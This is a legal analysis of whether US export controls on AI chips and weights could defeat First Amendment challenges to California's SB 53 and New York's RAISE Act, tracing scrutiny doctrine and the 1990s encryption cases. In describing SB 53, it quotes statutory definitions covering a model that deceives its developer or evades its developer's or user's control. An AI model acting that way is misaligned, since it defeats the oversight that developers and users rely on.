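# Export controls on AI chips and model weights as a less restrictive alternative to domestic AI safety mandates

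## The legal question and the two kinds of law it compares

Export controls on AI require a government licence before advanced chips, or in some cases AI models, may go abroad or to a foreign person. Domestic AI safety mandates place legal duties on AI developers at home, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting dangerous incidents to a state agency. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. A court may strike down a law that burdens speech because the government could have reached its goal in a way that restricts speech less, which lawyers call a less restrictive alternative. The legal question is whether export controls could be a less restrictive alternative to a domestic safety mandate.

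The question would reach a court in roughly this form. A company that builds frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) sues a state attorney general to stop the state from enforcing its safety law. The law requires the company to publish an account of how its models might contribute to mass death, and the company objects that this is compelled speech. The state answers that it wants to prevent a catastrophe. The company replies that the federal government can already keep chips and models out of dangerous hands by licensing exports, without requiring developers to publish anything. The strength of that reply depends on what each kind of law does.

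### Chips, weights and training computation

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers. Before training, the numbers are more or less random and the model produces nonsense. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them using a huge body of text or other data until the outputs become useful. The adjusted numbers are the model weights, and a frontier model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

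The size of a training run is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, and the number that matters for the law is 10^26. One chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, while 20,000 such chips would take about two months. Chips are attractive to control because a developer who cannot get many of them will struggle to complete a training run of that size.

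A developer can share a finished model in two ways. With hosted access, users send requests and get answers over the internet, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterward.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. It applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The core of these rules is a control list, which describes each item and the reason for controlling it. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Exporters apply to BIS, which can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

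In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that export regulations cover intangible technology as well as physical goods, and that under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, showing a controlled design to an engineer in San Francisco who holds an Indian passport and no green card counts as exporting it to India.

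BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which is quicker than using the list. The letter requires the company to get a licence for a particular item and takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein thinks BIS most likely relied on the same regulations in June 2026, when the government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

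Until that order, export law had applied to AI almost entirely through chips, apart from a short-lived 2025 rule that put some model weights on the control list. Rozenshtein thinks that, on the model side, export controls fit weights best because weights are the technology itself. The controls fit hosted access much less well, since they have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, and it is far from clear that remote use of a model is an "export" at all. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access.

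*§ 734.7 Published* (15 C.F.R. § 734.7), in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, as is putting it in a public library, distributing it at an open conference, or submitting it to a journal with the intention that it become public. There are two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under control unless it meets further conditions, and files posted online stay under control if a machine can use them directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver. As of August 2026, neither exception mentioned model weights. On a plain reading, a developer who posts an unclassified model's weights for everyone takes them out of the export regulations, although BIS has written exceptions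 before and could try to write another.

### What the state safety laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's came first, with the governor approving *Senate Bill No. 53*, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025.

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on this smaller group.

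A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which it would treat a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the precautions it would then take, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. The company sets the thresholds itself, and the state does not have to approve the framework. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons.

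Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

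Developers must file two kinds of report with California's Office of Emergency Services, both exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. SB 53 also protects employee whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil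 penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation.

All of this turns on the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of these things in the incident:

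- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form outside an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. It does not distinguish between foreign and domestic wrongdoers.

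New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now nearly the same as California's law. The governor signed a first version on December 19, 2025 and a replacement on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million line and definition of catastrophic risk, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. That 72-hour period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

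The RAISE Act also has a registration requirement that SB 53 lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pays its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement is not a licence in the usual sense, because the office does not have to judge the model safe. But the office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, so the burden on speech in New York may grow without a new statute.

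Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Some proposals go further still and would require approval before release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses one such scheme, in which a developer would need government clearance before it trained a model, released its weights or opened hosted access to it.

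The two kinds of law treat open release differently. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, making a model available to others for use, modification or copying is "deployment", so a developer that posts a new model's weights online triggers the duty to publish a transparency report. Under the export regulations, posting the weights is publication, which ends the government's control over them.

### The argument in five premises

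The developer's reply to the state can be set out as five premises:

1. The mandate burdens speech that the First Amendment covers.
2. Under the legal test that applies to that burden, the court must consider alternatives that would burden less speech.
3. Export controls burden less speech than the mandate does.
4. Export controls serve the mandate's goal about as well.
5. Export controls are available to the government that enacted the mandate.

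If all five hold, the court should strike down the mandate, or at least the part that burdens speech. If any one fails, this argument fails, but the court could still strike the mandate down because the developer may have a better alternative to offer. For instance, the developer could propose that companies send their risk summaries to a state office in confidence and publish nothing. California already uses that channel for risks from internal use, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as unworkable.

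The first premise is easiest to defend when applied to duties to publish. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, state the basic rule that the government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. The premise is weaker for other parts of the same statutes. A duty to follow one's own security practices and a ban on retaliating against employees both look like ordinary regulation of conduct. Both legislatures also made their laws severable, so a court can strike one provision and leave the rest in force. A judge would therefore probably consider the argument separately for each duty, and export controls might compare well with one duty and badly with another.

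Courts have several tests for laws that burden speech, ranging from lenient to so strict that few laws survive. The tests also differ in how much weight they give to less restrictive alternatives, from a great deal to almost none, so the second premise depends on which test applies.

The third premise looks strongest for chips. Hardware falls outside the First Amendment altogether, according to Mark and Scher, so requiring a licence to ship processors would not seem to restrict speech. The premise looks weaker for model weights, and weaker still for access to a running model, where a company would need a licence to reach its intended audience.

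The fourth is about fit. Export controls restrict who can receive an item and where, while the state definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model that escapes its developer's control inside the developer's own building in California. A developer could answer that the test does not require a perfect substitute. Much of the argument depends on how close the substitute must be, which is a question of case law.

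BIS is a federal agency and the existing mandates are state laws, so California cannot put an item on the federal control list. This mismatch would disappear if Congress regulated the field instead of the states. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would place federal catastrophic-risk duties on large developers and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target model development. A developer challenging a mandate of that kind could point to export controls run by the same government as a less restrictive alternative.

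### No ruling yet on a frontier safety law

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a free speech challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The nearest case concerns another California statute, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing that it compels speech. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to halt enforcement while the case goes on. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, however, he applied a stricter test than courts have usually applied to business disclosures, under which a court checks whether the law is more extensive than necessary. He thought it too early to decide whether AB 2013 was, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

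A frontier safety law could fare worse in court than AB 2013 because the likelihood that a model will help someone build a weapon is a judgement, whereas the source of training data is a fact. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, blocked a state law requiring online businesses to report on the risks their products pose to children, partly because it made them "opine on" those risks. A summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment looks similar. In such a law's favour, the same court upheld a city's required warning to phone buyers about radiation exposure despite disagreement over the danger, and SB 53 has developers describe their own thresholds and findings in their own words.

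On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Judge Bernal in the AB 2013 case, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A broad ruling for xAI could also affect the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief on California's side, told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean towards the state.

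## What counts as a less restrictive alternative in free speech law

The weight a court gives the export control argument depends first on which test it applies to the safety law. Justice Clarence Thomas set out the main tests in his majority opinion for the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). A law that targets speech because of what it communicates is "content-based" and faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. A law that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that restricts only unprotected speech, such as fraud or defamation, needs just a rational basis, and courts do not look for alternatives.

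A developer would argue that SB 53 is content-based because it orders companies to write about one subject, catastrophic risk. The state would probably ask for a more lenient test for business disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The Court declined to require the least restrictive means, so the export control argument would have almost no force under that test. But Judge Bernal applied a stricter test to AB 2013, which gives developers some reason to hope that a court would do the same for SB 53.

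### Strict scrutiny

The clearest example is *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000; full text on FindLaw). Cable companies scrambled premium channels so only paying customers could watch them, but bits of picture or sound sometimes leaked through. Congress worried that children would see or hear sexual material this way. Section 505 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 therefore required operators to block sexually oriented channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

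Most operators showed the channels only late at night, since better scrambling was expensive. For two-thirds of the day, nobody in their areas could watch them, including adults who lived alone. Households did 30 to 50 percent of their adult viewing before 10 p.m., so the law suppressed much speech that adults had a right to receive. The law was content-based because it did not cover the same signal leakage from other channels.

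The trial court found an alternative in section 504 of the same Act, which required operators to block any channel, free of charge, for a subscriber who asked. The court thought this would protect children as well as section 505 did, as long as operators told customers about it, for instance in their monthly bills.

While a court order kept section 505 on hold for more than a year, section 504 was the only blocking rule in force, and fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers asked for blocking. The government had to prove that so few asked because blocking did not work. It could not rule out the trial court's two other possible explanations, that parents might not have known about blocking or that leaking signals might not bother many people. Its evidence of a problem was a handful of complaints over 16 years and an expert's estimate that 39 million homes could be exposed, which it had never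 checked with a survey. The case was at best a draw, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the tie goes to free expression".

The government also objected that the trial court had compared section 505 with an improved section 504 that did not exist. Kennedy answered that once a challenger offers a plausible alternative, the government must prove that it would be ineffective. He dismissed the objections that blocking might be inconvenient for parents or sometimes fail. Some children would be exposed under either blocking or the late-night rule. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting for four justices, accepted the basic principles but disagreed about how to apply them.

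Four years later, in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the same five Supreme Court justices applied this reasoning to the internet. The Child Online Protection Act threatened operators of commercial websites with a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting material harmful to minors, though they could defend themselves by showing that they had checked visitors' ages. The proposed alternative was filtering software on home computers. Filters burdened less speech because adults could switch them off and no website owner risked prison. They also seemed likely to work better. One witness estimated that 40 percent of the material came from abroad, beyond the Act's reach, and a commission created by Congress had rated filters more effective than age checks.

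In *Ashcroft*, Kennedy stated the test more exactly as whether the law is "the least restrictive means among available, effective alternatives". The government must prove that the alternative would be less effective, not merely that it has flaws. Kennedy also rejected asking whether the new law would add something to existing regulations, because almost any restriction on speech could pass that test.

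In *Playboy*, the government had to prove the alternative "ineffective", while in *Ashcroft* it only had to prove it less effective than the law. This difference in wording matters if export controls would prevent some AI catastrophes, but fewer than a safety mandate would, because they would then be less effective without being ineffective. Kennedy read *Playboy* as setting the *Ashcroft* standard when he cited it, so a state could probably win by proving that export controls would be less effective than its mandate.

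In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court ruled on a preliminary injunction and sent the case back for trial, partly because the evidence about the internet was five years old. It also invited the trial court to consider alternatives that Congress had enacted in the meantime. A judge in an AI case would presumably also want current evidence about export controls.

In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court said it had only once held, in a free speech case, that a law triggered strict scrutiny and survived it. A safety mandate subject to strict scrutiny would therefore be at serious risk of being struck down even if export controls were a poor alternative.

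### Intermediate scrutiny

Intermediate scrutiny goes back to *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The law protected the card as proof of registration and applied regardless of the message a person meant to send by destroying it. Because the burden on protest was incidental, the government needed only an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a restriction no greater than was essential to that interest. Some courts later applied this test to export controls on encryption software.

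The "no greater than essential" test is easier to pass than strict scrutiny, despite its similar wording. The Supreme Court clarified this in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a case about New York City's control of the sound at concerts in Central Park. The government must show that it would achieve its interest less effectively without the law, and that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A court may not strike the law down simply because a less restrictive alternative would adequately serve that interest.

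Even a content-neutral law can fail if the government ignores obvious alternatives. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that made it a crime for most people to stand on a public sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. The law was meant to keep entrances safe and clear, but it also kept away people who only wanted to talk quietly with patients. The Court found that Massachusetts had not seriously tried the "less intrusive tools readily available to it". The state could not identify any prosecutions or injunctions against individuals outside clinics since the 1990s.

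Massachusetts already banned deliberately blocking clinic entrances, and it could have passed laws narrower than its 35-foot buffer zone. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to a federal law against intimidating patients and a New York law against following and harassing people within 15 feet of a clinic, according to the ABA Journal's *35-foot buffer zone for abortion-clinic protests violates First Amendment, SCOTUS rules*. He added that the government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, not just that its chosen measure is easier.

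*Ward* and *McCullen* are in tension but can be reconciled. A content-neutral law does not fail merely because a less restrictive alternative exists. However, if the government has left suitable tools unused, that is evidence that the law burdens far more speech than it needs to. A publication requirement would therefore be easier to defend if the legislature had first considered confidential reporting.

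*Paxton* shows the difference between the two tests, and the alternative was again filtering software. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that the state could encourage parents to install filters. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law 6–3, even assuming that filters would work as well or better. In the majority's view, the earlier internet laws had banned speech between adults, while Texas only asked adults for proof of age, which they had no right to refuse. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought Texas should not be free to restrict adults' access if it could protect children without doing so.

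The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar* makes it harder for governments to avoid strict scrutiny. Colorado bans conversion therapy for minors, which is therapy that aims to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The state defended the ban as a rule about professional conduct that burdened speech only incidentally. The Court rejected that defence by eight votes to one in the case of a counsellor who only talks with her clients (Haynes Boone, *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law*, 2026). It sent the case back to the lower court to apply strict scrutiny, so it did not change the rules on less restrictive alternatives.

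Developers will cite *Chiles* when a state describes its safety law as a regulation of conduct, but the comparison is limited. Reason's *Why SCOTUS Ruled 8–1 Against Colorado's 'Conversion Therapy' Ban* (2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's objection that Colorado had prescribed which views the counsellor could express. SB 53, by contrast, leaves developers free to reach and state their own conclusions about risk.

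### When national security is involved

Courts are less willing to second-guess the government about alternatives when the threat is foreign. The only law that passed strict scrutiny, by the count in *Paxton*, banned knowingly giving material support to foreign terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The challengers wanted to teach two such groups how to pursue their aims peacefully, such as by using international law. A less restrictive law would have banned only support for violence. But the Court accepted the government's judgement that even peaceful help could free up a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. In *Paxton*, the Court called this an unusual application of strict scrutiny because it relied on deference to the executive branch's view of the facts.

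The challengers in the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) did no better with their alternatives. Congress had effectively banned TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed that this burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data about 170 million American users, an interest unrelated to what people say on the app. TikTok and its users proposed four alternatives:

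- requiring disclosures about the use of data;
- restricting the sharing of data;
- adopting a security agreement that ByteDance had proposed to the government;
- using the Act's general procedure for designating dangerous apps, instead of naming TikTok in the statute.

The Supreme Court gave the same answer to all of them. Congress has latitude in designing content-neutral rules, and this law was not substantially broader than necessary because a sale would lift the ban. The Court distinguished *McCullen* because the government had not ignored less restrictive approaches that had already proved effective. Officials had negotiated with ByteDance over the security agreement in 2021 and 2022 before deciding it was inadequate.

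Gorsuch agreed with the result but looked at some of the alternatives more closely. Warning TikTok's users would not protect other people whose names and phone numbers were in those users' contact lists. A ban on sending data to China would not deter Chinese agents, who had little to fear from American penalties, and the software might be too complex for anyone to detect violations. Enforcing such a ban might also require the US government to monitor Americans' data, which would raise its own constitutional problems.

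The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that heard the case first, had also considered the proposed agreement and other options. It concluded that the law would pass even strict scrutiny.

This deference would probably help Congress more than California, since foreign affairs are a federal responsibility. A developer can more naturally propose export controls as an alternative to a federal mandate than to a state one, but Congress can also ask for more deference to its view that the controls are not enough.

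### What an alternative has to do

Taken together, the cases require that an alternative burden less speech than the challenged law, serve the same interest, work about as well, and be available to the government.

When courts compare the burdens of a law and its alternative, they count money and inconvenience only if these lead to less speech. In *Playboy*, the government argued that blocking devices might cost more than Playboy's channels earned, so that operators would drop the channels. The Court rejected the argument because the government had no evidence that enough households would ask for the devices. By the same logic, if selling chips is not speech, chip controls could be less restrictive than a duty to publish a few pages, even if the controls cost a manufacturer billions of dollars in sales and the duty costs little. But courts also count any speech that the alternative suppresses,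 which could be a problem for controls on model weights.

The alternative must also serve the interest behind the challenged law, which the parties may dispute. In *Playboy*, the government said it wanted to support parents. When that argument began to fail, it claimed a separate interest in protecting children whose parents did nothing. Kennedy did not think that interest compelling enough to justify such a broad restriction. A state is better off defining its interest in the statute. The definition in SB 53 includes models that escape their developer's control and does not mention foreigners. A developer challenging the law would prefer to describe the interest as keeping dangerous AI away from hostile actors.

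Courts compare the alternative's effectiveness with what the law would actually achieve. The late-night rule did nothing for children who watched after 10 p.m., and the Child Online Protection Act did not cover foreign websites. California would therefore need evidence that publishing safety frameworks makes a catastrophe less likely, which may be hard to find for disasters that have never happened. Under strict scrutiny, a lack of evidence on either side counts against the state. Under intermediate scrutiny, a reasonable prediction backed by substantial evidence can be enough.

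An alternative can be available even if it does not exist yet. In *Playboy*, the alternative that defeated the government's law was an improved version of section 504, and in *Ashcroft* it was enough that Congress could encourage families to use filters, even if it could not require them to. A developer could therefore propose stronger export controls than the present ones. But in each of these cases, the government defending the law could have adopted the alternative itself. In *McCullen*, the Court mentioned a federal clinic law but suggested that Massachusetts pass a similar one. A state defending an AI safety law would argue that it cannot adopt export controls itself.

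### When export controls and a mandate work together

Export controls and a safety mandate might each prevent some catastrophes that the other would miss. Suppose there are ten ways for a frontier model to cause a catastrophe. The mandate guards against four of them, and export controls guard against five, including two of the mandate's four. Together they guard against seven.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the court asks whether the government would achieve its interest less effectively without the mandate. It would, because protection would cover five dangers instead of seven. The mandate should therefore survive unless it burdens substantially more speech than necessary.

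Strict scrutiny could produce the opposite result. On a literal reading of *Ashcroft*, a court would compare the two measures directly and find that export controls guard against five dangers and the mandate against four. The mandate would then fail, even though it alone prevents two kinds of catastrophe. The state could not defend the mandate just by pointing to this extra protection, because Kennedy ruled out that argument.

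The state's best reply would be to define its interest more narrowly, as preventing the four dangers that the mandate addresses. Export controls deal with only half of those dangers, so they would clearly be less effective. Judges might be suspicious, since a government could defeat any alternative by defining its interest as exactly what its law does. But the state would have a better case than the government had in *Ashcroft*, where filters and age checks were two ways of stopping children from seeing the same pornography. A chip licence and a report about a model that deceived its developer deal with different problems, so a court could reasonably decide that the licence is no substitute for the report.

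## The cryptography export cases: Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Export controls have themselves been challenged as restrictions on speech, which complicates a developer's argument that they are the less restrictive option. In the 1990s, Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued the federal government over export controls that limited their ability to share encryption code. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The courts had to decide whether computer code is speech and, if so, when the government may require a licence to send it abroad.

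### Why encryption needed an arms licence

Until late 1996, the State Department controlled exports of encryption under the same law as exports of weapons. Its Munitions List included software that could keep information secret, along with tanks, body armour and radar. The government was concerned that the spread of good encryption would leave American intelligence agencies with intercepted foreign messages they could not read.

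By 1996, encryption also had many civilian uses, from cash machines to private email. On November 15 of that year, President Bill Clinton ordered that export control of nonmilitary encryption be moved to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration was the forerunner of BIS. The bureau issued its rules on December 30. Encryption programs for civilian use no longer counted as weapons, but exporters generally still needed a licence for every country except Canada, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) explained in one of its rulings for Bernstein. Clinton's order specified that the software was controlled because of what it could do, rather than because of any information it conveyed.

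The Commerce rules were stricter on encryption than on other software. The exclusion for published software and the exemptions for fundamental research and teaching did not cover encryption programs. Posting code on a website counted as an export if people abroad could reach the site, unless the publisher took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. Printed code needed no licence, although the bureau reserved the right to control print that a scanner could easily read.

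All three lawsuits centred on source code, the text that programmers write in a language such as C. People who know the language can read it, but a computer can run it only after a program called a compiler translates it into object code, a sequence of 0s and 1s.

### Karn: the book and the disk

In February 1994, Karn asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier, needed an export licence. Part Five contains source code for several encryption methods. The department replied that the book needed no licence. Karn then asked about a disk containing the code from Part Five, which the department classified as a "defense article" on the Munitions List. Without a licence, he could send the code to a reader in Paris on paper but not on a disk.

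Karn lost two appeals within the State Department and went to court. Judge Charles Richey (1996) ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List, but Karn could still argue that the licence requirement violated his constitutional rights.

Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the contents of the disk, which included explanatory comments as well as code. The government said it wanted to control the disk because encryption software would help foreign intelligence targets hide their communications, and Karn did not dispute this. That reason had nothing to do with the ideas in the code, so Richey treated the rule as content-neutral and applied the *O'Brien* test.

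Karn did not deny that the government could control these exports or that intelligence gathering was important. He argued that the control achieved nothing, because people abroad could already get the same encryption methods from the internet and other sources, or because the methods were so weak that the National Security Agency could break them. This was a serious objection, since a licence requirement does little good if its targets already have the code. But Richey refused to consider it. He thought Karn was really disagreeing with the President's foreign policy, which was not for judges to scrutinise. He also declined to weigh the harm to speech against the benefit to security, because that would have required him to examine how much damage the disk could do.

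Richey discussed narrow tailoring only briefly. He noted that Karn had not argued that the rule was substantially broader than necessary, or shown that anything stopped him from spreading information about cryptography by other means. Richey also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently. A reader could type or scan the printed code into a computer, but Karn conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk.

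The D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls during the appeal. The appeals court did not rule on Richey's free speech analysis. Karn continued his challenge under the new rules, and a brief from his law firm, Venable (1998), repeated his claim that controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment.

### Bernstein: licensing without safeguards

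Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make a political argument. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into an output that does not reveal the input. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around any such function. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function. Bernstein thought the program showed that the government's distinction between encryption and hash functions was absurd.

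In 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. The department told him he needed a licence for the source code and for an academic paper describing the method. He sued in February 1995, and the department dropped the requirement for the paper four months later.

Bernstein won his first three rulings from Judge Marilyn Hall Patel. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech for First Amendment purposes, which no court had done before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's chronology of the case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel (1996) held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it occurs. The Commerce Department had just taken over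 the licensing, so Bernstein challenged its rules too, and Patel struck those down in August 1997.

Patel's 1997 opinion is especially critical of the exception for printed code. The government said encryption posed a serious threat to national security, yet it let anyone send the code abroad on paper. Its lawyers conceded that a skilled person could turn the printed version into working software, so the rule hindered only "the more inept". Patel thought the people who posed the greatest threat would also be the most willing to make the effort. However, she thought the First Amendment allowed some regulation of encryption, and she limited her order to Bernstein and people who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. She then put the order on hold during the appeal.

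The Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Bernstein on May 6, 1999. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas precisely, even if most people cannot read either. The government argued that code was different because it could directly control a computer. Fletcher replied that source code must first be compiled and that people write it partly for other people to read. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "even one drop" of direct functionality could cancel the protection expression would otherwise have.

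The licensing system failed because officials had almost unlimited discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no more specific criteria. The bureau had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, so the government could delay a scientist's publication indefinitely. An applicant could appeal a refusal within the bureau, which had to answer in "a reasonable time", but could not ask a court to review the final decision.

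Fletcher emphasised that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she left open whether object code has the same protection. She also did not decide whether the controls were content-based or content-neutral, because licensing speech without safeguards would be unconstitutional either way. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, which would have been a much stronger justification for stopping speech in advance. Her reasoning therefore left room for a licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and court review.

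Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas but thought most people wanted encryption code for what it did. He saw its export as closer to supplying a tool than to speaking. Nelson thought Bernstein might have a valid claim about his own activities but should not have been able to challenge the whole set of rules. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but acknowledged that Nelson had a point about code's function.

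On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion in Bernstein's favor. The government loosened the rules again before that panel could hear the case, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel's court.

Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. The government answered in a 2002 brief that anyone making encryption source code public now had to send only an email notice instead of applying for a licence (*Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*). At a hearing that October, its lawyer assured Patel that researchers at conferences would not have to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. She never decided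 whether the new rules were constitutional (Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*), and told him he could come back if the government threatened to enforce the rules against a specific activity.

### Junger: source code as protected speech

Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. He sued in August 1996, according to the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. The next year, the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were on its control list. He could export the printed first chapter of his textbook without a licence, but he needed one to export an electronic copy that contained the controlled code.

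In July 1998, Judge James Gwin of the federal district court in Ohio ruled for the government. In the text of the ruling that Junger circulated, Gwin reasoned that a recipe gives instructions to a cook, while source code performs the task itself, like the circuitry inside a telephone. He accepted that programmers sometimes use source code to exchange ideas, but thought this was rare. He found the controls content-neutral and permissible, and he would not let Junger bring a facial challenge to them as a prior restraint.

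The comparison with circuitry is not very convincing, because source code cannot run until someone compiles it and Junger wanted to post his programs to teach. But Gwin was right that a person who receives source code can usually turn it into a working program with little effort, which is not true of an article about encryption.

The Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed Gwin on April 4, 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000), in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Courts still consider what the code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it, but not when deciding whether the First Amendment applies.

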